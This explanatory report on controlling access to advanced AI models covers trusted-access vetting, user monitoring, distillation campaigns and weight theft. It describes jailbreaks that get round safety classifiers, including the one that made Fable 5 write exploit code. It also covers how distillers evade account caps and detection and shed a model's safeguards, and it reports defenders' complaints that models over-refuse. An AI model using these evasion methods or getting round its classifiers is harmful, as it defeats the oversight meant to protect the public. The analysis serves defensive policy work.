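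Expiring keys are cheap, and sellers of ordinary software have used expiring licences for decades. The keys add little protection without protected hardware, because a customer who can read the machine's memory can copy the weights while the key is valid. The machine also needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back. There is no well-documented large-scale use of expiring keys to withdraw advanced models from customers' machines.

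#### Split computation

The developer could instead keep part of the model. A language model consists of many layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. Ines's firm might run most of the layers on its own machines while the developer runs a few essential ones. For every piece of text the model produced, the firm's machines would send their intermediate results to the developer and wait for the developer's layers to process them. The developer could end access at once by refusing to process any more, leaving the firm with an incomplete model.

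This method needs no special processors, but it does need a fast and permanent connection. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and normally has to finish each before starting the next. If a message takes 40 milliseconds to reach the developer and come back, an answer of 500 tokens takes an extra 20 seconds:

500 × 0.04 seconds = 20 seconds

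A modern model that works on a task for hours may produce hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 300,000 tokens, the waiting alone would add more than three hours. The developer could reduce the delay by doing its share of the work in a data centre near the customer, but it would have to do this for every customer and pay for the machines.

Split computation also creates a security problem for each side. The customer sees everything that goes into and comes out of the missing layers, and can use this data to train a replacement for them. The developer may be able to reconstruct some of the customer's text from the intermediate results. That would defeat the purpose for Ines's firm, which wanted its own copy to keep its code private.

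Splitting a model so that access to it can be withdrawn remains mostly a research idea. Companies routinely divide large models among processors within one data centre, where connections are extremely fast. Petals, a volunteer project that began in 2022, divides open-weight models among computers in different places so that people can share hardware, but anyone can download the complete models elsewhere.

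#### Whether a customer would accept a switch

Some of the customers who most want their own copy would be reluctant to accept even a switch that worked perfectly, because they want a model that keeps working when the connection fails or the supplier changes its mind. In his memo, Michael cited the mere possibility that Anthropic could disable Claude as a reason to exclude the company, and a developer that offered the Pentagon expiring keys would actually have that power. A commercial firm might be more willing to accept a switch, particularly if it would otherwise get no access.

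The developer can still refuse to supply the next version, which becomes a stronger threat as the installed one falls behind, but the customer would keep the copy it already has. The developer should therefore install a model it can't switch off only if it is prepared for the customer to keep that version permanently. Until it is, the customer can use the model on the developer's servers or wait.

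## Deciding who is admitted, and checking who they are

A developer that hosts its own model can shut out one user and leave everybody else connected, but only if it knows which accounts belong to that user. Many online services don't know this because they ask only for an email address and a payment card, so a person who loses one account can open another under a different name. Some AI developers have therefore adopted know-your-customer (KYC) checks from banking, where they help to prevent money laundering. The provider finds out who a user is, whom they act for and what they intend to do, and keeps checking for as long as they have access.

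In April 2025, OpenAI began verifying the identity of organisations that used its API. Avivah Litan, an industry analyst, told IT Brew (2025) that the scheme checked organisations but not the individuals inside them, and that preventing misuse would also require attention to how users behave. The schemes of 2026 do more to check individual users and their behaviour. Most concern computer security, where the same model can help defenders and attackers.

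### The steps of a check

Suppose Ines's firm wants a model that will not refuse when she asks it to prove that an attacker could exploit a flaw in the billing software. The firm applies for a trusted-access tier, which has fewer safeguards and is open only to verified users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide to the company's scheme as of October 2026, lists what applicants must provide, and OpenAI has similar rules for its scheme, Daybreak.

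An individual first proves their identity by showing an original passport or other government photo document, and may also have to take a live selfie. OpenAI turns away anyone under 18 and does not offer Daybreak in every region.

A firm also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and only an owner or administrator of its account can apply. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up itself, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. The provider can then connect the account to a legal entity and a named person who works there.

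Purpose is harder to check. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The user may want to repair the code or to break into a system that runs it, and the request reads the same either way. The provider therefore looks at the applicant's job. Ines would describe what her team does and how it would use the model. A company team that wants to practise attacks must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show evidence of competence, such as recognised certificates or a redacted report from an earlier test.

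Under OpenAI's contract, business customers also vouch that their answers are true and promise to report any changes. A customer can still lie, but a false answer breaches the contract, and a customer whose approved accounts are misused has to cover the resulting claims against OpenAI.

A thief can steal an honest firm's access, so the provider also asks about the firm's own systems. For the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, a firm must use multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to sign in. It must also replace its API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, the tier will stop accepting long-lived keys, and staff will need a sign-in method that resists fake login pages. The higher tiers also require background checks, devices that the organisation controls, and limits on outgoing network traffic.

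Anthropic relies on firms to attest that they have these measures in place. OpenAI can check one of its requirements directly, which is that individuals sign in to Daybreak with a physical security key. When a user registers the key, it sends signed information about which model of key it is. Nobody can copy the secret stored on the key to another device.

After approval, the provider monitors what the user does. Anthropic keeps participants' requests and answers to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Safeguard classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, flag the suspicious ones. OpenAI may then review the whole account. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques, and that a series of conversations is more likely than a single question to show which kind of user is asking.

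Both companies reserve the right to end access at their discretion, and OpenAI can do so without a refund. Removal from a tier is milder than a ban. A Daybreak user who no longer has a registered security key loses the special access but keeps the ChatGPT account at the standard level, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. To regain special access, the user has to fix the problem, verify their identity again and reapply.

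### Connecting an approval to an account

On most Anthropic products, approval has no effect by itself. In the console for API customers, an administrator has to assign the approved tier to a workspace, a section of the firm's account with its own members. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* says the tier applies only in the workspaces it is assigned to. Ines's firm might assign it to a workspace for its three security engineers and keep a chatbot that answers hospitals' billing questions in another. If one of the engineers misuses the model, the firm can remove him from the workspace or Anthropic can withdraw the tier from the firm, and the chatbot keeps running either way. OpenAI lets API customers switch Daybreak on and off for each project, and changes take effect within about 15 minutes.

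If the three engineers share a single API key, the provider cannot tell which of them sent a request. Anthropic's console requires customers in the two higher tiers to turn off API keys.

Cutting off a whole group takes more planning. A provider can separate one group of users from the rest only if it has recorded what defines that group. In June 2026, Anthropic shut down two models for everyone because it could not separate its users by nationality. Before admitting anyone, a developer should therefore list the groups it might have to remove, such as everyone in a certain country, everyone who came through a certain reseller, or everyone approved using the same kind of document. Each added group means collecting more information about people who have done nothing wrong, so the list should include only groups the developer can imagine having to cut off.

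### From fifty partners to open applications

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's first large scheme of this kind, was by invitation. In April 2026 the company gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and withheld it from everyone else. The partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, were to use it on their own most important systems, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic. Willison (2026), a software developer who had not been given access, noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he found the danger credible and the wait reasonable.

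On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose partners for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and for most of them it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, as well as many organisations whose software others depend on. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

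Choosing partners by the damage an attack could do suits a first stage. When the maker of a web browser fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the new version benefits, including people who will never have access to the model. The rule does less for users of smaller products. Ines's firm would probably not qualify, and nobody else is likely to examine its billing software. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and volunteer maintainers would need the most advanced tools. Two hundred partners are at most about a thousandth of that number.

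The Cyber Verification Program is for some of the others. Organisations and individuals apply to it, and it has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
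| Red Team Access | Authorised practice attacks and writing attack programs | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though demand has made it longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

All three tiers include recent Mythos models, with different safeguards. An independent researcher with a passport could therefore apply for access to a Mythos model in October and hope for an answer in two days. Six months earlier, Anthropic had restricted the first Mythos model to about 50 organisations. Every tier prohibits some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data.

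OpenAI aimed for a wider group from the start. It began a pilot in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, and in April it announced an expansion to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that no company should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. OpenAI wanted objective criteria, and checks that it could gradually automate. However, GPT-5.4-Cyber, the most permissive model at the time, went first to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

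In August OpenAI divided the scheme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Defenders had been complaining that the leading models refused too much of their work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue removed the outer filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model. Daybreak Red provided GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained further so that it refused less. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published by OpenAI, reports a test using requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of the requests with its filters and 2.0 percent under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent.

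For requests like these, admission to Blue changed almost nothing, because the model's training still made it refuse. Blue is meant for more ordinary defensive work, which the test did not measure. A wrongly approved Red user could do far more, so it makes sense to spend most of the checking effort on that tier. Within Red, OpenAI has since also required organisations to get separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber and to connect to it only from internet addresses on an agreed list.

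### One model with two sets of safeguards

A developer can serve the public and a vetted group with the same underlying model, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. In Fable 5, the public version, classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered the flagged requests instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and expected them to catch some harmless requests, but they flagged requests in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

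Mythos 5 was the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic planned a third version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on. A developer can match the safeguards to a user's work this way, so that a biologist doesn't also get help with hacking.

This design makes it easier to act on a suspicion. If Anthropic thinks a Mythos user may be misusing the model, it can restore the safeguards while it investigates, and the user still has a very capable model for any work the safeguards don't block. If the only choices were full access or none, a provider would hesitate to cut off an important customer on weak evidence.

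The public version has the same abilities as the restricted one, and only the classifiers keep unapproved users from reaching them. Anyone who finds a reliable way around the classifiers, known as a jailbreak, can skip the identity check. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a jailbreak that would work on any request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Vetting users is therefore only as effective as the safeguards on the public version.

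### The government's part in choosing users

Until the summer of 2026, American developers chose their own early users. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directed federal agencies to design a voluntary framework. The National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covered. A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and would work with the government to select those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. An earlier draft had a 90-day period, according to Lawfare, and some critics worried that even a voluntary review could turn into licensing.

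Just Security points out that the order does not define "trusted partner", say how long the partners' early access lasts, or set terms for when anyone else may use the model.

OpenAI was the first to try something similar, before the framework existed. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The group had roughly 20 members, whom OpenAI did not name, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about the partners' participation, while The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving access customer by customer.

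OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected that government approval of this kind should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and partners abroad. It accepted a short delay as the best route to a general release, which followed in July. Quartz (2026) described the arrangement as a government-curated access list that went beyond the voluntary review in the executive order.

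Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest model. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). On the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, the government also let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders.

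Anonymous sources told CNBC that by mid-July officials were taking over the choice of partners for future models as well (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One source said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that companies alone decide their timing and scope. Both schemes' public rules still leave most admissions to the developer. Anthropic mentions joint review with the government only for its highest tier, although early access to unreleased models may work differently.

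The administration completed its framework in August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still secret. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), large companies had seen the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, also from September, described companies competing to become trusted partners without knowing how the government chose them.

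The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. That fairly describes OpenAI's position, since the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's models offline two weeks before OpenAI's preview. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that there is a wider shift in which decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics.

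The government could reasonably have some role, because intelligence agencies may know that an applicant is a front for a foreign state, which no developer could learn from a business registry. But an agency can warn a developer about particular applicants without drawing up the whole list, and it can publish its general criteria while keeping the intelligence secret. Secret criteria also make it harder to withdraw access fairly, because a company that never knew why it was admitted cannot tell what would cause it to lose access, or argue that its removal was a mistake.

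### How access reaches other people

Identity checks apply to the person who signs up, who may not be the person using the model. People have resold access to closed models, and outsiders have reached restricted ones through authorised organisations. Anthropic has also identified large-scale attempts to distil Claude's abilities into competing models.

OpenAI's contracts prohibit customers from sharing their approved credentials or selling the abilities that come with them, and require them to report suspected misuse at once. Limits on the number of users also help. If a firm in one of Anthropic's higher tiers exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until its user count is back within the limit. Requiring a physical security key means that a user can't share access just by passing on a password. None of these measures stops an approved engineer from typing in a friend's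 questions and sending back the answers, so the provider still has to watch for work that doesn't fit the purpose the firm described.

Some sharing is legitimate. For example, a small hospital with no security staff might hire a security firm to test its systems. Anthropic requires separate approval for such work, and its rules depend on how much control the customer has. The firm's staff may use Claude and give the hospital a finished report. A defensive product may use Claude in the background if customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for special access in products that let customers write their own requests to the model.

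According to OpenAI, its partners can also build its security models into their own products and services. This brings the models to organisations that would never apply for access themselves, but, as with resale through a cloud company, OpenAI may know less about who is using them and why. In such cases the partner has to keep records of its customers, because otherwise the developer can stop one abusive customer only by cutting off the partner and everyone it serves.

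### Weighing the costs of checking

Every check refuses some honest people and admits some dishonest ones. No developer publishes its real error rates, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose 100 attackers and 9,900 defenders apply for a tier. A moderate check refuses 90 percent of the attackers and 5 percent of the defenders. A strict check refuses 95 percent of the attackers, but it asks for so much evidence that 15 percent of the defenders fail.

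| | Moderate check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers admitted | 10 | 5 |
| Defenders admitted | 9,405 | 8,415 |
| Defenders refused | 495 | 1,485 |

The strict check keeps out five more attackers and 990 more defenders, so it is worthwhile only if one attacker with access does more harm than 198 defenders do good. That may be true of a model that will write almost any attack program, but it is less likely for one that mainly helps people analyse malicious software. If monitoring usually lets the provider catch an attacker and cut off access within a day, each mistaken approval does less harm, and the provider can admit more people.

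Among defenders, small organisations are more likely to fail these checks. A little-known testing company that wants access to Anthropic's middle tier needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services and proof of recent work. Independent researchers cannot apply for that tier, however skilled they are. A provider would choose these rules because the evidence they require is easy to check and hard to fake, but they measure how established an applicant is as much as how trustworthy it is.

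Another obstacle is that some applicants can't afford the model. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks, nonprofits and the maintainers of open-source software. Subsidies don't help applicants who lack the required paperwork.

Monitoring reduces customers' privacy. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, Anthropic introduced a rule to keep business customers' data for 30 days. It promised not to train models on the data and to log each time an employee looked at it. For Ines's firm, the data would include the hospital software's code and a description of how to break into it, both of which thieves would want. A firm that refuses to let anyone keep such material may have to do without the special tier.

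Anthropic is developing a system that will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud accounts they control. Until it is ready, customers who buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock need an exemption to join the Cyber Verification Program, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of flagged requests.

Developers also have commercial reasons to favour some applicants. The companies with the most widely used software are often a developer's largest customers or investors, so Glasswing's first partners would look much the same whether Anthropic had chosen them for safety or business reasons. Published criteria, like those of the Cyber Verification Program, at least let a rejected applicant check its case against them. The GPT-5.6 preview had neither public criteria nor a public list of partners.

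Honest users can also lose access through mistakes in the checking process. In the autumn OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification system, removed the affected individuals from Daybreak Blue and apologised. Those individuals had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or tell the applicant why it failed, perhaps because an explanation would help impostors. An honest applicant whose record contains an error therefore cannot find out what to correct.

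## Limiting what users can carry away

Even an honest user who passes every check accumulates material each day. Ines's collection of saved reports grows for as long as she has access, and withdrawing that access removes nothing from it. A developer that wants users to keep less has to set limits before anything goes wrong.

Suppose the model finds 20 serious flaws a week in the firm's products and the programmers can repair 12. After five weeks Ines has a list of 40 unrepaired flaws. If the developer then withdraws the model, the programmers lose its help in writing repairs, and the list stays on her server, where it would be very useful to a thief. The developer could require firms to test code only as fast as they can repair the flaws found, and to delete each attack program once the repair is released. An honest firm would lose little, since finding flaws faster than it can repair them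 does not make its customers safer.

Users can also accumulate ordinary answers. One answer about a spreadsheet is harmless, but a few thousand good ones can be enough to train another model in some of the same skill.

### How distillation works

In distillation, developers train one model, called the student, on the answers of a stronger model, called the teacher. Suppose a company wants its own model to get better at repairing software. It collects programming problems, sends each one to the teacher and saves the answers. It then throws out the bad answers, which is fairly easy with code because the company can test it automatically.

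Then the company trains the student on the rest. The training program shows the student a question and the first part of the teacher's answer, and the student gives a probability to every word that might come next. The program adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability of the word the teacher actually wrote. Over the whole collection, it tries to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ log P(teacher's next word | question and answer so far)

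After many such adjustments, the student model tends to respond as the teacher would, even to prompts the teacher never received.

The teacher can also grade several of the student's own answers, and training then makes the student more likely to write answers like the best ones. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using Claude to grade answers in this way.

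AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Once they had saved the answers, OpenAI could not have stopped the training by closing their accounts, and they could have reused the examples to train a later model. Even deleting the examples after training would not have undone it, because the trained model keeps what it has learned in its weights.

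### What a student learns and what it misses

Distillation works best for skills that the saved answers demonstrate. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, produced mostly with its own model R1. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved about 73 percent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest. R1, which is about 20 times as large, solved about 80 percent.

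Distillation works less well for whatever a model's answers leave out. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters often scored these imitations as highly as ChatGPT, but tests of factual knowledge showed that the imitations had picked up its confident style and few of its facts. A small student model also has less capacity for knowledge than a large teacher. The Reuters review likewise concludes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

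The most worrying omission from a distilled model is the original's safeguards. A provider's classifiers are separate systems that a distiller never receives, and the distiller can leave any refusals out of the training set. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also argues that general reasoning ability carries over to subjects the answers barely mention. In the company's experiments, distilled models could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the saved exchanges contained little about either, though Anthropic gives no figures. If the result holds up, blocking dangerous questions isn't enough to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, because harmless answers about mathematics and code also pass on some of that ability.

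### What the developers have counted

Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, has published the most detailed counts of suspected distillation by Chinese companies. An exchange here means one request and its answer.

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
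| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | More than 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| Zhipu, also known as Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |

The campaigns disclosed in February together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) gives an earlier count for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. This count partly overlaps with the one in the table.

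Other developers have made similar complaints. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a February memo to a congressional committee (Taipei Times, 2026). Just Security quotes OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect the outputs automatically. Google identified more than 100,000 prompts in a campaign aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models. The attempts that Google blocked during 2025 came from private companies and researchers around the world, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

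These counts come from companies that compete with the accused, and outsiders cannot see the logs behind them. The counts also measure what left the service, which may be more than anyone used for training. Anthropic alleges, for example, that Moonshot passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Anthropic believes Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges, but doesn't know what share.

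Some of the training material may have come from people who never meant to supply any. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from services people used to access the model. A developer could close every account SenseTime ever opened without affecting transcripts collected this way.

### The American advisory and the Chinese reply

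On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, sided with the developers. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development work.

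The advisory also asserts that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot used answers from a hosted model to help build one whose weights anyone can now download. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June and suspended it that month, and Moonshot announced K3 in July, so any answers from Fable 5 probably affected only a late stage of K3's training. Anthropic's September report also says that most of the requests it traced to Moonshot went to Opus models.

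The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, after that period. The mistake doesn't clear DeepSeek, but the agencies published little of their underlying evidence, so readers have to trust that they handled the rest more carefully.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) confirms that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models.

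The ministry is right about the technique, and both Anthropic and the American agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate. They object to the false accounts and the breaches of terms of use, because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to train competitors. Publishers of open-weight models have usually given permission in advance. But this dispute matters less to someone designing a staged release than to the companies, because a student model learns just as much from answers its developer obtained honestly.

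The two sides also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason these models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when American officials made the claim about Kimi K3 in July, researchers replied that there was no evidence for it and pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

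The counts make it fairly clear that somebody has collected answers on a very large scale, but not how good Kimi or Qwen would have been without them. Finding out would require training the same model with and without the disputed data, which only the accused companies have the means to do. It is therefore a guess to call the data the main reason for the models' quality, or even one factor in it. A cautious developer should still assume that a well-funded competitor can learn something useful from a public hosted stage.

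### Comparing the limits

The number of answers a distiller collects is

accounts × requests per account per day × days

A distiller with 1,000 accounts that each send 500 requests a day collects 500,000 answers a day, or 15 million in 30 days. If the developer stops all the accounts at the end of day 3, the distiller keeps 1.5 million. The table compares this with other limits. The row for a smaller early group assumes that reducing the number of users to a tenth also reduces the number of the distiller's accounts to a tenth.

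| Limit | Answers collected in 30 days | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 million | None |
| Cap of 100 requests a day | 3 million | Heavy users have to wait |
| Early group a tenth of the size | 1.5 million | Nine in ten people have no access yet |
| Hidden reasoning | 15 million, but less useful for training | Users cannot check how the model reached an answer |
| Logging alone | 15 million, with a record of what left | The provider stores users' private material |
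| Detection on day 3 | 1.5 million | The provider blocks some of them by mistake |
| Cap of 100 and detection on day 3 | 300,000 | Waiting and mistaken blocks |

Caps are simple, but they apply to each account, and a distiller may have thousands of accounts. In Anthropic's earlier count for Alibaba, each account averaged about 26 requests a day, so a cap of 500 a day would probably have made little difference. At the peak of Alibaba's later activity, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each, and a cap of 100 would have cut that sharply. But if Ines wanted the model to read 2,000 files of billing code, one per request, lowering the cap from 500 to 100 would lengthen the work from four days to 20. The developer can reduce this delay by raising the cap for customers who explain why they need more requests.

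A small early group limits what users can carry away more than the table suggests if the developer also checks who its members are. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its restricted models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and all the campaigns it found targeted its public models. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because distillers could use capable public models instead and Anthropic can only report what it notices.

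Hiding a model's reasoning makes each answer less useful for training another model. Current models often write out long intermediate steps before they reply, and a model trained on those steps can learn how to solve a problem as well as what the solution looks like. Claude therefore shows users a summary of its reasoning. Anthropic reports that some companies still recovered part of the full text, and it has since added more protections. Hiding the reasoning also takes away one way for honest users to find mistakes. If Ines asks whether a payment function is safe and the model answers yes, a summary may not show that the reasoning never covered two payments arriving together.

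Logging doesn't by itself limit what users can carry away, but without logs a developer can't recognise a distillation campaign or later work out what it has lost. A distiller's request for help with data analysis looks like anyone else's. Anthropic says the sign of distillation is a huge number of similar requests from coordinated accounts, all aimed at a few skills that are valuable for training. Seeing that pattern requires comparing many users' requests, so logging reduces privacy even for people who never do anything suspicious.

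A developer that acts sooner has less evidence, so it wrongly blocks more honest users. Suppose there are also 200,000 honest accounts, and a rule that acts after three days wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of them, or 1,000. A rule that waits seven days might block only 0.05 percent, or 100. Waiting spares 900 honest users but gives the distiller another 2 million answers. The developer can make this tradeoff less severe by slowing suspicious accounts down or asking them to verify their identity before blocking them. Anthropic now requires verification in some such cases.

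The American agencies suggest that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. This would be bad for many honest users. If a developer wrongly blocks Ines, she can complain or use another tool. But if it quietly gives her worse answers, she may trust them and leave a flaw in a hospital's software.

Blocking a distiller also achieves less if it comes back with new accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second group. In the example, a distiller that lost its 1,000 accounts every three days but replaced them immediately would still collect 15 million answers in a month. If replacing them took a week each time, it would collect 4.5 million. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together.

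The period just after a launch matters most. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half of its traffic to it. A developer could start each new model with low caps and raise them after reviewing the first few days of use. This would delay some honest users' larger projects by a week or so, which seems acceptable.

A developer should also avoid treating the number of answers collected as a measure of harm. The distiller in the example needs less than 15 minutes to collect 5,000 answers, as many as the Shanghai researchers used, and even in the strictest row of the table it gets 60 times that number. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than the real campaigns collected. Caps and quick detection are therefore better at preventing broad imitation of a model than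 at protecting one narrow skill. If that skill is dangerous, the developer has to keep the model from demonstrating it to unvetted users.

There is some evidence that safeguards can limit distillation. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to collect Fable 5's hacking skills but gave up because the model's safeguards made the results poor. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. If a developer protects only its newest model, distillers may use its older ones instead, so it has to review those at every new stage.

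### Theft of the weights

All of these limits depend on the developer keeping the weights to itself. Once someone steals a copy, the developer can no longer withdraw access to it, whatever the planned stage of release. The developer may not know about the theft, since the original file is still in place.

Developers' public promises mostly concern how hard they will make it to steal a model's weights. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard, ASL-3, with more than 100 measures. For example, a second person has to approve access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The standard aims to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but it doesn't promise to stop government hackers who single out the company and are prepared to spend heavily. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks also call for stronger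 security as models become more dangerous. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights.

Limiting outgoing data slows the theft of a model's weights because the files are so large. At one byte per weight, a model the size of Kimi K3 fills 2.8 terabytes. If the servers could send out only 5 megabytes a second, copying it would take about six and a half days, which would give the security team time to notice. Honest users would not notice the limit as long as it left enough room for their answers, which are tiny in comparison. But a busy service sends out many answers, so the developer may have to raise the limit as it admits more people, which would let a thief copy the weights faster.

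## Preparing a withdrawal and carrying it out

Shutting off a hosted model is easy, but a badly planned shutdown harms customers who have built products on it. Many customers also run AI agents, which use a model to carry out long tasks without a person approving each step, and a shutdown may interrupt those tasks partway through. The developer should decide beforehand who can order a shutdown and what customers will use instead, because there may be little time to plan once a withdrawal is needed. In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw two models in a single evening.

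### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners on Tuesday 9 June. Within days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding, and the news soon reached the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday during a call about something else. They referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

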